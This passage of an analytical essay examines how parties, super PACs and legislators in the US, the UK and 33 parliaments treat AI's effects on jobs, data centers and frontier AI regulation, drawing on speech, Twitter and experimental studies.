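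Other Democrats proposed less. At the webinar that Mills covered, the campaign adviser Andrew Mamo proposed training and perhaps rules on AI layoffs. He acknowledged that such rules would be hard to enforce and that his side did not yet have a "robust policy response". He also opposed a national ban on building data centers, because some regions want the development. A year earlier, Niquette and Cook had noted that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and the former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg were urging lawmakers to move faster but proposing little. According to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025 to build expertise "in partnership" with AI companies and others.

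Much of the disagreement is about how many jobs will be left. Retraining makes sense if AI destroys some kinds of work and creates others. If there are too few jobs for retrained people, a guarantee makes more sense, though it would cost far more. Neither camp can tell from the layoffs so far which will happen. Both remedies deal only with lost work, so a Democrat who wins on either one takes office without a proposal about frontier AI.

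Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who ran for Congress, is the main exception. When a pro-industry group attacked him for wanting to regulate AI, he answered that he was standing up to a handful of billionaires "to protect our jobs, our kids' minds, and our security". Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law, so he had a reason most candidates lack to bring up security.

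### Republicans between growth and populism

The Trump administration also talks about AI's effect on jobs, but presents it as good news. Kevin Hassett, then director of the National Economic Council, predicted in 2025 that productive workers would earn "a heck of a lot of money" thanks to AI. A White House official told Niquette and Cook that AI would help workers rather than replace them, and that leading in AI would help the US create jobs and lower prices. Many Republicans also say the country must stay ahead of China. In December 2025 Trump signed an order meant to limit state AI laws, which the administration regards as an obstacle to these goals. One of Trump's advisers admitted that the party wanted to win the AI race but hadn't really worked out what winning meant.

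Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, makes nearly the opposite case. On his podcast he told workers that the companies need them only until robots are available, and "then they'll toss you aside like trash". The best-known populist on AI in Congress is Josh Hawley of Missouri. In 2025 he and Warner introduced a bill that would require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI. NOTUS named Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as Republicans who had made regulating AI a priority, but found that most Republican candidates supported the technology.

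Republicans in the states are similarly divided. Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio defended data centers in 2025, saying they "bring other jobs into the state". In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis promoted an AI bill of rights that failed to pass, and Byron Donalds, a congressman running to succeed him, signaled support for it and announced a federal bill on data centers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

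Hassett and Bannon both frame AI as a jobs issue, so a researcher who only counts speeches about AI and work would put them in the same category.

The parties as a whole are closer on AI than their loudest members are. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) drew on a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The average Republican and the average Democrat scored about the same on jobs, safety, regulation and national security. They clearly differed only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These averages can hide divisions within a party. A party split evenly between people who agree with Hassett and people who agree with Bannon would average near 3 on jobs, as would a party in which nobody had a view.

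### Two candidates and an issue nobody owns

Under Petrocik's theory, candidates stress the issues their party already owns. Neither party owned AI in 2026, but candidates can link it to an older issue on which their party has a reputation.

Sherrod Brown, the former Democratic senator from Ohio, spent heavily on a message about data centers in his successful campaign against Senator Jon Husted. Brown built his career on labor and trade and has one of the strongest reputations on jobs in American politics, so presenting AI as a threat to workers would have been a natural choice. His campaign was the top spender in Absecon's count, at $437,238, and one of its ads called Husted the "Face of Data Centers". Brown may also have run ads about AI and layoffs, which Absecon would not have counted.

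Brown's choice makes more sense as a party strategy. Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio, and Republicans spent nothing. Elsewhere, Democrats used data centers to talk about the cost of living and favors for rich donors, which are easy subjects for a party out of power to campaign on. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran ads calling the incumbent senator "Data Center Darline" and accusing her of caring more about a data center than about living expenses.

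Marsha Blackburn fits the theory better. She was running for governor of Tennessee and had worked on children's online safety for years. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that the first Tennessee ad from a group that wants AI safeguards promoted her Kids Online Safety Act and a bill to write Trump's call for a national AI framework into law. Protecting children and supporting Trump are both easy messages for a Tennessee Republican. An allied group backed Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska for wanting to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries, which suits a party with a reputation for being strong on defense. Outside groups made these ads, though, so they show what strategists thought would work, and the candidates might have chosen different messages.

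Both cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because a competent strategist can connect AI to almost anything. The theory is more useful for predicting which AI risks candidates will leave out. Security risks fit the Republican theme of defense, and layoffs fit the Democratic theme of workers. Loss of control doesn't fit a theme that either party already owns, so a candidate who wants to campaign on it has to explain it from scratch.

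### Where the AI companies' money went

Super PACs are political committees that may accept unlimited contributions and spend them on independent advertising. Two rival super PAC networks spent heavily on AI policy in 2026. The donor figures here come from Koltai, and the sums for the Bores race from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
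|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders ($125 million in all) | Anthropic ($40 million to the network's nonprofit) |
| Arm for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
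| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, since the gift could free up the nonprofit's other money for elections. Another group, with ties to two Trump advisers, announced that it would spend at least $100 million, according to ABC News. Two Democratic operatives started a group called Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include union members and AI safety researchers.

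AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. By Sledge's count, the two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and about two-fifths of that went to Bores's race, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a defeat for AI regulation.

After that, the networks mostly stayed out of close races. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In a safe district, the primary effectively decides the seat, and a group can gain an ally without taking a side between the parties. Fox News reported one such plan to spend $1.5 million on three candidates in reliably Republican districts. The network did better in Republican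 primaries than in Democratic ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026).

The few large expenditures on close races went badly. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost to Andrews. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won safe races, but most of their money in competitive races supported losing candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had concluded by October that AI money in politics was not working.

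### Advertisements that leave out AI

Much of this money paid for ads about subjects other than AI. Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah praising the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates similarly backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump.

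According to a June report carried by ArcaMax, both networks had "largely shied away" from ads that mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the closest the ad for Gober came to mentioning AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China".

Each network mostly campaigned on whatever issues would move voters in a district. There were exceptions on both sides: Leading the Future attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI, and the early Public First ads for Blackburn and Ricketts dealt with AI policy. Choosing issues this way makes sense if the aim is to win the seat. An industry group is probably wasting its money if it reminds people of AI in a year when they dislike it, and a safety group may win more votes by talking about Trump than about model testing.

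### What a winner learns from the money

American Mission spent about $372,000 on the ad for Gober, and he won the nomination. The ad described him as a fighter and a Trump conservative but did not mention AI, so the votes he received do not show what Republicans thought about it. Gober knows who paid for the ad. He may already have agreed with Leading the Future, since he told CNN that he wanted to champion the innovators in his district, but its donors were the only people who spent money on him because of AI.

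Adam Kovacevich, founder of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". He said Leading the Future warns legislators that it will target them if they push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First promises to support legislators who push for regulation. Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington told NOTUS that outside money was keeping many Democrats from leaning heavily on AI regulation.

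The data center ads at least showed voters where candidates stood, but they may lead to fewer bills than one would expect for $173 million. In Sulkin's study of winners' advertisements, attacks on an opponent did not predict later legislative activity, and "Face of Data Centers" and "Data Center Darline" are both attack ads. But incumbents often take up their challengers' issues, so some of the next data center bills could come from Republicans who were re-elected despite such ads.

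Members of Congress who kept their seats may also draw lessons from who lost. Newsweek reported the day after the election that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI boosters. That count alone is little evidence that boosting AI hurt them, because boosters may have been just as common among the Republicans who won. Nervous members may still conclude that it did, especially if they saw a colleague lose after an ad about a data center.

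## How parties in 33 parliaments talk about AI and work

American campaign ads about AI in 2026 were mostly attacks, but legislators who speak about AI and work tend to be much friendlier to the technology. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzed 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments gave between January 2023 and April 2026. More than half of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work were ways of promoting AI. An earlier study by Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared debates about AI in general in four legislatures, including the US Congress, but its data stop in 2024.

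### From 1.5 million speeches to 5,317

The 33 countries include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Chueri and Törnberg needed official records that separate one speech from the next, so the countries are not a random sample. They used floor debates in the lower house, or in the single house where there is no upper one.

The researchers first searched for words related to AI, automation and algorithms in each language. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. The search returned 19,411 speeches. A language model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each one in the original language and kept the 5,317 that concerned work. Of these, 3,076 linked AI directly to aspects of work such as wages, tasks or monitoring. The rest linked AI to work more loosely, for instance through productivity.

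The language model also recorded each speaker's diagnosis, meaning whether the speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and the response the speaker wanted. Two members who both ask for translators to be retrained would have the same response but different diagnoses if one says AI will put translators out of work and the other says it will make them more productive. A speech could receive up to two diagnoses and two responses.

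A researcher checked the results by coding 538 speeches by hand. The language model agreed with the researcher 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. It did somewhat worse on diagnoses and responses, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.88. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the human's labels that it found, and 1 is perfect.) A second person coded 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent. Errors of this size could not make a response that accounts for half of the total look rare, but they could noticeably change the figure for the rarest response. The model was not given the speaker's party, though many speeches reveal it.

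### Separating party from country

If Spanish politicians of every party are gloomy about AI, a simple average would make any party family with many Spanish speeches look gloomy too. Chueri and Törnberg therefore sorted parties into seven families and estimated the share of speeches with a given frame, *p*, from several parts:

log-odds of *p* = overall level + year + party family + country + individual party

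The log-odds of *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a share of 50 percent has log-odds of 0. Suppose, as a made-up example, that belonging to the conservative family adds 1.5 to the log-odds of calling AI an opportunity. In a country with average views, where the country term is 0, a conservative party would call AI an opportunity in 82 percent of its speeches. In a more pessimistic country, where the country term is −1, the same party would have log-odds of 0.5, or 62 percent. The 20-point drop comes from the country term, and the conservative effect is still 1.5.

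The model treats the country and individual-party terms as draws from a common distribution. This pulls the estimate for a party with three speeches toward the average but barely changes the estimate for a party with three hundred. The results by party family are still averages, so they could hide a party that disagrees with the rest of its family.

### Four responses to AI at work

| Response | Examples | Share of all responses | Largest topic within it |
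|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, AI in public services | 55.2% | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | A say for workers, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% | Copyright, creative work and media (36.1%) |
| Training | Reskilling, AI literacy | 20.6% | Reskilling employees (45.6%) |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% | Income support and safety nets (64.0%) |

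Earlier research on automation suggested that politicians would argue about how to compensate people who lose out. Chueri and Törnberg expected regulation and enablement to be more prominent, and they found just 125 mentions of compensation. One explanation they suggest is that too few people have lost out so far to form a constituency. Compensation was somewhat more common in the 3,076 speeches directly linked to work, but it was still a small minority.

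*AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, a summary from the Institute for the Future of Work, describes an analysis of an OECD survey in which anxiety about automation strengthened support for a basic income or a robot tax. The public may therefore support such policies more than its representatives do, but the gap is smaller than it looks. Chueri and Törnberg count a robot tax as a restriction, so speeches in favor of one would not raise the 2.3 percent.

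The 21.8 percent figure for regulation overstates how much legislators want to restrict AI for workers' sake. Chueri and Törnberg used a computer to group summaries of the speeches by topic, and the largest group under regulation was about copyright and protecting creative work and media. Another 23.7 percent of the regulation responses concerned regulation designed to be compatible with innovation. Safeguards against displacement made up 27.2 percent, and rules on platform work and on software that manages workers made up 13.0 percent. These last two groups are about 40 percent of the regulation responses, so only around 9 in every 100 responses overall were mainly about protecting people at work by regulating AI. This estimate is rough because the topic grouping was an exploratory part of the study.

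A legislator can therefore talk about AI and jobs without proposing any restriction on AI. Most of the speeches in these parliaments are closer to Kevin Hassett's promise of higher pay than to Steve Bannon's warning to workers. Even warnings about work can be reasons to promote AI. Of the speech content that described AI as a threat to work, 14.8 percent was about falling behind in the AI economy, and the natural remedy for that is more AI. Promoting AI doesn't make a legislator hostile to safety rules, since a government can both subsidize AI and test it. But a legislator who wants AI adopted quickly to create jobs has a reason to resist a test that would delay a new model.

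### The radical right sides with adoption

Party families differed little in how often they talked about AI and work, so none of them owned the issue in that sense. They differed a lot in what they said:

| Party family | Threat or opportunity | Leading response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% of speeches mention a threat, under a third an opportunity | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | Threat more often | Regulation and enablement about equally |
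| Social democrats | Both about equally | Enablement and investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives, radical right | 80–86% mention an opportunity, about a third a threat | Enablement and investment |

The percentages cover speeches with a clear diagnosis, and a speech can count under both headings.

Unlike Bannon, radical-right parties mention threats from AI only slightly more often than the mainstream right does. This is surprising because studies in several countries have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support these parties, which would seem to give them a strong reason to attack AI. Chueri and Törnberg think they rarely do so because national strength and the danger of falling behind are familiar themes for the radical right, while workplace regulation is not.

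Social democrats, the traditional parties of organized labor, seem to contain two groups. Their speeches about AI's threats mostly call for regulating it, while those about its opportunities overwhelmingly call for enabling it. A social-democratic government could do either, depending on which group runs the ministry. The radical left most consistently wants restrictions but seldom has enough seats to pass a bill by itself.

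Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favor enablement, after accounting for party family, country and year. Opposition parties leaned toward describing AI as a threat and favoring regulation. This gap is smaller than the gap between party families, and it doesn't prove that taking office changes anyone's views. If it does, some of the candidates who won by attacking AI will soften their positions once they are responsible for economic growth.

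### A small subject that is growing

Speeches that mentioned AI or related technology rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. The share of these speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches about AI and work therefore rose from about 0.19 percent of all speeches to 0.57 percent, or roughly one in 175.

In the same figures, speeches that mentioned AI but did not concern work also grew, from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent of the total. Work therefore took a larger share of the debate on AI even as the rest of the debate grew. This is weak evidence against crowding out, because the other speeches include everything from AI in hospitals to false hits from the keyword search, and discussion of loss of control could have shrunk among them.

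Chueri and Törnberg did not measure attention to loss of control. If a member asked for tests on frontier models because developers might lose control of them, they would have discarded the speech as irrelevant to work. If the member also mentioned layoffs, they would have coded only the part about work. We therefore can't tell from the study whether legislators who worry about jobs are more or less likely to worry about loss of control.

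A count of bills might also show a very different balance between promotion and restriction than the speeches do. A member can give a speech without a coalition, and a government can often promote AI through the budget without a separate AI bill.

### What the study found in the United States

Speakers in the United States, Canada, Taiwan and Germany were among the most inclined to see AI as an opportunity, while those in Spain, Chile, Belgium and Italy were more inclined to see it as a threat. The American result fits poorly with American advertising, in which hardly anyone defended data centers, but the difference could have several explanations.

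The American speeches come only from the House of Representatives, so they leave out Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders, two of the senators who have warned most loudly about AI and jobs. The data end in April 2026, before the general election campaign, and the US result does not separate Democrats from Republicans. Chueri and Törnberg treat the national figures as descriptive because parliaments differ in their procedures and record-keeping.

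### Britain: training for workers, no frontier AI bill

Labour won the 2024 British general election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill to do this. Over the same period, AI's effect on jobs became a bigger political issue, so Britain is a reasonable place to look for signs that attention to jobs crowds out action on other AI risks.

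At first, British ministers said little about job losses. In *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*, Powell (2026) complained that the government was promoting AI as an industrial revolution while keeping silent about the disruption, even though two-thirds of British adults expected AI to contribute to unemployment. By September, Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, was warning of a job shock and a "populist backlash" (IBTimes UK, *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy*, 2026).

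When the government responded, it mostly offered training and research. In a written answer on November 30, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions listed £23 million more for an institute studying AI's economic effects, free AI training for every adult, and training and work placements for young people. A September answer, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), was much the same. Neither mentioned limits on employers or payments to people who lose their jobs.

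Ministers gave other reasons for not legislating on frontier AI. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacked the data centers to build it and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. The technology lawyer John Buyers replied that this overstated the law, since developers who train on unlicensed material usually risk a lawsuit rather than a criminal charge. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea that Britain could "pass a law and these risks will go away".

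Liz Kendall, formerly the cabinet minister responsible for AI, comes closest to the pattern we would expect from crowding out. In *Prepare or decline*, Kendall (2026) called jobs "arguably the more immediate and pressing concern" than existential risk and asked for far more public money for British AI companies. But Kendall also wanted independent checks on companies' safety claims and openness about serious incidents. Kendall objected to a purely British law because the most powerful models are American and Chinese, and a dangerous AI could cause harm "just as easily" from abroad.

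None of these politicians attributed the lack of a frontier AI bill to time spent on jobs. A desire for growth may explain both the training schemes and the missing bill. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* argued openly that the UK was too dependent on American technology investment to limit AI development, and should instead protect workers and share out the gains.

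The risk of losing control of AI still came up in Parliament, in connection with a cybersecurity bill. On October 12, Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) told the House of Commons that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks", for example by having near misses reported. Later that month, Smith (*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026) reported that the government had proposed a clause with broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

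On November 27, attackers hit the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which answers questions about AI and jobs. Three days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior members of Parliament that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Liaison Committee, *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, 2026). He also quoted a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He proposed passing the cybersecurity bill and reaching an international agreement on keeping humans in control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

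The strongest demand for one came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a dangerous model or to demand access to one before release. The committee argued for safety rules largely on the economic grounds that people and companies will not adopt AI they don't trust. Some of the evidence it cited came from its April hearing on AI and the future of the workforce.

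## Whether the way the public talks about AI moves legislators

Public talk about AI and jobs may not change what legislators do about either. Researchers can test this by following voters and legislators over time to see who raises a subject first, or by changing what legislators hear and watching how they respond. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, has used both methods to study AI. The data run from 2017 to early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when AI was still a specialist subject in most legislatures.

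### Who brought up AI first

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million Twitter messages from the public with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all about AI and dated from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keywords to sort them into three frames. The innovation frame covers growth, productivity and new businesses. The competition frame covers the contest with China, and the ethics frame covers bias, transparency, human rights, safety and similar concerns. A message could fall under several frames or none.

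None of these is the jobs frame. The innovation frame is economic, but it mostly covers what a country gains from AI and barely touches on layoffs. Loss of control would fall under the ethics frame, if it came up at all, and Schiff notes that "AI safety" became a prominent frame of its own only later.

Two series that both grow over time will look related even if they aren't. To account for this, Schiff used autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models, which predict a series from its own recent behavior. If the public tweets unusually often in some week, the test is whether Congress also tweets more that week than its own past would suggest.

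ARIMA compares two groups at a time within the same week. Schiff therefore added a vector autoregression, which handles all three groups together and looks at earlier weeks:

Congress this week = constant + Congress in the last two weeks + public in the last two weeks + *Times* in the last two weeks + error

The model gives each past week its own weight and has matching equations for the public and the *Times*. The public "leads" Congress if the public's past weeks improve the forecast for Congress when the model already uses Congress's own past.

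The table shows the ARIMA results. "More" means one standard deviation above normal, a sizable but not unusual change. The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the two series were unrelated.

| Frame | Rise in congressional tweets when the public tweets more | p-value | Rise in public tweets when Congress tweets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 22.4% | 0.003 | 2.4% |
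| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 | 1.7% |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 | 2.8% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 | 1.4% |

The vector autoregression showed the same pattern. Public attention accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no such influence on the public. The effect was small in absolute terms, as a week of high public attention went with about one and a half extra tweets from the whole of Congress.

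Schiff concluded that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI in general, but has no special influence when it talks about ethics. The conclusion about ethics is less certain. The ethics effect could be due to chance, but that doesn't show it is smaller than the innovation effect. The estimates are 0.26 extra tweets per week for ethics and 0.46 for innovation, and the p-values imply a standard error of just under 0.2 for each. If the errors are independent, the gap of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.26, so it is too small to distinguish the two effects reliably.

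The trends are better evidence. Ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Someone other than the general public probably got Congress talking about the ethics of AI.

### Why coming first is weaker than causing

Suppose a company demonstrates a laundry-folding robot on a Friday, and enthusiasts post about it that night. The following Wednesday, a congressman's press secretary reads about the robot in a trade newsletter and posts about it. In weekly data, the public leads Congress, even though the press secretary saw none of the enthusiasts' posts.

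Schiff warns against reading the results as strictly causal and notes that the models leave out elections and focusing events. He argues that a hidden common cause is less likely because the influence runs so clearly in one direction. That argument is weaker if enthusiasts hear about AI developments before congressional offices do, because a common cause would then produce the same one-way pattern.

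Schiff's sample may also not represent the public. It consists of messages with the hashtag #AI, and people who use that hashtag are probably keener on the technology than most. A claims handler who has just lost a job is more likely to complain to the neighbors than to post with the hashtag.

By Schiff's account, *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) studied Congress and the public on Twitter across 100 policy topics and found that the general public did not lead Congress, although more attentive groups, including each party's own supporters, had a modest influence. AI may be an exception, but people who tweet with #AI are arguably an attentive group themselves, in which case the two findings agree quite well.

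### An email experiment on 7,300 state legislators

Researchers can avoid the timing problem by choosing at random what legislators read. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email.

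Some emails contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Others contained neutral facts and a fact sheet. A comparison group got only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also emphasized either economic and geopolitical implications or social and ethical ones. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, and who clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

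Engagement was 30 percent higher among legislators who got a story than in the comparison group. If 10 in every 100 of the comparison group had clicked, 13 in every 100 would have clicked on the story. Expert information raised engagement about as much, which surprised Schiff and Schiff because people so often call for more technical expertise in AI policy. Ethical framings did as well as economic ones with legislators of both parties.

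Legislators from well-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did legislators from states that had not yet passed a law on AI. The second result makes sense if the emails mainly affected legislators new to the subject.

The emails were assigned to legislators at random, so they caused the extra clicks. But clicking takes little effort, and in some offices an aide may have done it. A legislator can also read about Robert Williams and attend the webinar without ever introducing a bill.

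This experiment and the Twitter study seem to conflict on ethics. Legislators responded reasonably well to emails about it, but the public's tweets about it had no clear effect. This may be partly because the Twitter estimate is too noisy to rule out an effect. The emails also came from a think tank offering a webinar, which is a more useful contact for a legislator than thousands of strangers on Twitter. If legislators are open to ethical arguments but mostly hear them from advocates and academics, we would expect both results. That would also fit the sharp rise in Congress's attention to ethics while the public's barely changed.

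Neither study tested a warning about layoffs. The closest framing in the emails was economic and geopolitical, so we can't tell from these studies how legislators would have reacted to a story about a laid-off claims handler.

### How an AI bill becomes partisan

Getting a legislator's attention may not help much if the way people talk about AI also splits the parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) combined a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. The survey ran from late 2021 to early 2022, and only about 2 percent of the legislators they emailed took part. Republicans made up 65 percent of respondents, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

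Nearly two-thirds of these legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. The parties disagreed more about formal government regulation, which 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans supported.

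On labor automation, 30 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 12-point gap could well be chance. The low share in both parties is more notable than the gap. Among Democrats, 65 percent thought the risks outweighed the benefits for autonomous weapons, and 51 percent thought so for police use of AI.

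Jacobson and colleagues looked for whatever turned an AI bill into a fight between the parties, and they describe four triggers: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill lands in. Their cases were all laws that passed:

| Law | Main requirement | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Open records on the software that rates defendants' risk before trial | Unanimously in favor |
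| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants if AI reviews their video interviews, and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that let AI alone choose whom to interview must report applicants' race | A small group of Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test for discrimination and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and schools must pause new purchases of facial recognition | Some Republicans in favor |

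The Idaho bill shows how much the definition of the problem matters. Supporters first said that the software allowed racial bias, and opponents denied that the bias existed. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then argued instead that the problem was secrecy, saying "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box." Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and voted unanimously for the rest of the bill.

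In Illinois, legislators' agreement depended on the policy tool. Few people object to telling applicants that a computer will analyze their interview. When a later bill added reporting on race, a Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water", but some colleagues thought even reporting without enforcement was too much for small businesses. Agreement on mild tools can also hide a deeper disagreement. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that a notice alone would let employers justify using the software without addressing discrimination.

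Colorado's two bills drew different witnesses. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the insurance bill, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics supported the bill limiting facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security trade group and one from the software company Clearview AI. The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from being only about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates look for the policy area where their bill will cause the least conflict.

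Businesses sometimes support regulation. The head of the bail insurers' trade group was central to drafting the Idaho bill, since software that gets more defendants released before trial is bad for bail insurers. Copyright owners may now be supporting regulation too, which would be consistent with how often members of the 33 parliaments talked about creative work when they called for regulating AI.

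A bill about AI layoffs could set off most of these triggers. It moves AI into labor policy, where unions and employers have opposed each other for a century. A duty to report layoffs is fairly mild, but a tax on automation or a job guarantee is not. Loss of control looks more like Idaho's black box, a new problem on which neither party has a fixed position. Jacobson and colleagues argue that agreement is easier on problems of that kind, so the lack of fixed positions may make loss of control easier to legislate on, even though it also makes the issue awkward to campaign on.

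The research covered only bills that became law. A bill can also die because nobody cares enough to fight over it, and these cases can't show how often that happens.

### Whose priorities state legislators follow

State legislators take cues from some people much more than others. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) collected more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, trained a program to sort them by topic, and tracked whose attention to a topic shifted before state legislators' did. CSMaP summarized the research in *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), and the Journal of Politics has since published it as *Bottom Up?* (2026).

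Legislators followed the public in their own state, especially committed partisans who pay close attention to state politics. They also followed members of Congress and, to a lesser degree, local news media. The president and national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had little effect. The study covers policy topics in general and has the same weakness on causation as Schiff's, but its findings held in two separate years under different presidents.

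If AI works like other topics, a statewide poll showing that 70 percent of people are worried should matter less to legislators than a few hundred party activists who keep raising the subject. The young union members in Michigan who feared for their careers would have disproportionate influence, at least with Democrats. If members of Congress talk about AI mostly as a jobs issue, state legislators are likely to start doing the same, whatever their own constituents say.

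### Worry, attention and laws on climate change

Tweets and clicks are only distantly related to laws. Climate policy offers a better-measured comparison, because Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2018), in *The importance of salience*, counted how many of nine climate policies each state adopted each year from 2004 to 2010. They split salience into "problem status" and "attention". Problem status is the share of people who think climate change is a problem, which is close to what pollsters measure as concern. Attention is whether people make any effort to find out about it.

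They measured problem status with national polls, and estimated each state's opinion from how different groups of people answered and how many people from each group live in the state. They measured attention with Google searches for global warming, climate change, acid rain and pollution. They included acid rain because many people confuse it with climate change.

| Change from the lowest state to the highest | Extra policies per year |
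|---|---|
| Share of people who see climate change as a problem | Less than 0.5 |
| Google searches on the environment | 1.5 |
| Membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group | Almost 2 |

Attention to AI was associated with roughly three times as many additional policies as worry about it. The combination of attention and a large membership group was also strongly associated with new laws. States with Republican majorities adopted fewer policies.

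Bromley-Trujillo and Poe say that their model is correlational. Most of the differences are between states, and New York, where people searched the most, differs from Delaware, where they searched the least, in many other ways. People might also search for a policy because their state has just passed it. To check this, they used the previous year's searches, which still predicted about one extra policy. But a state with many searches one year probably has many the next, so this only partly answers the objection.

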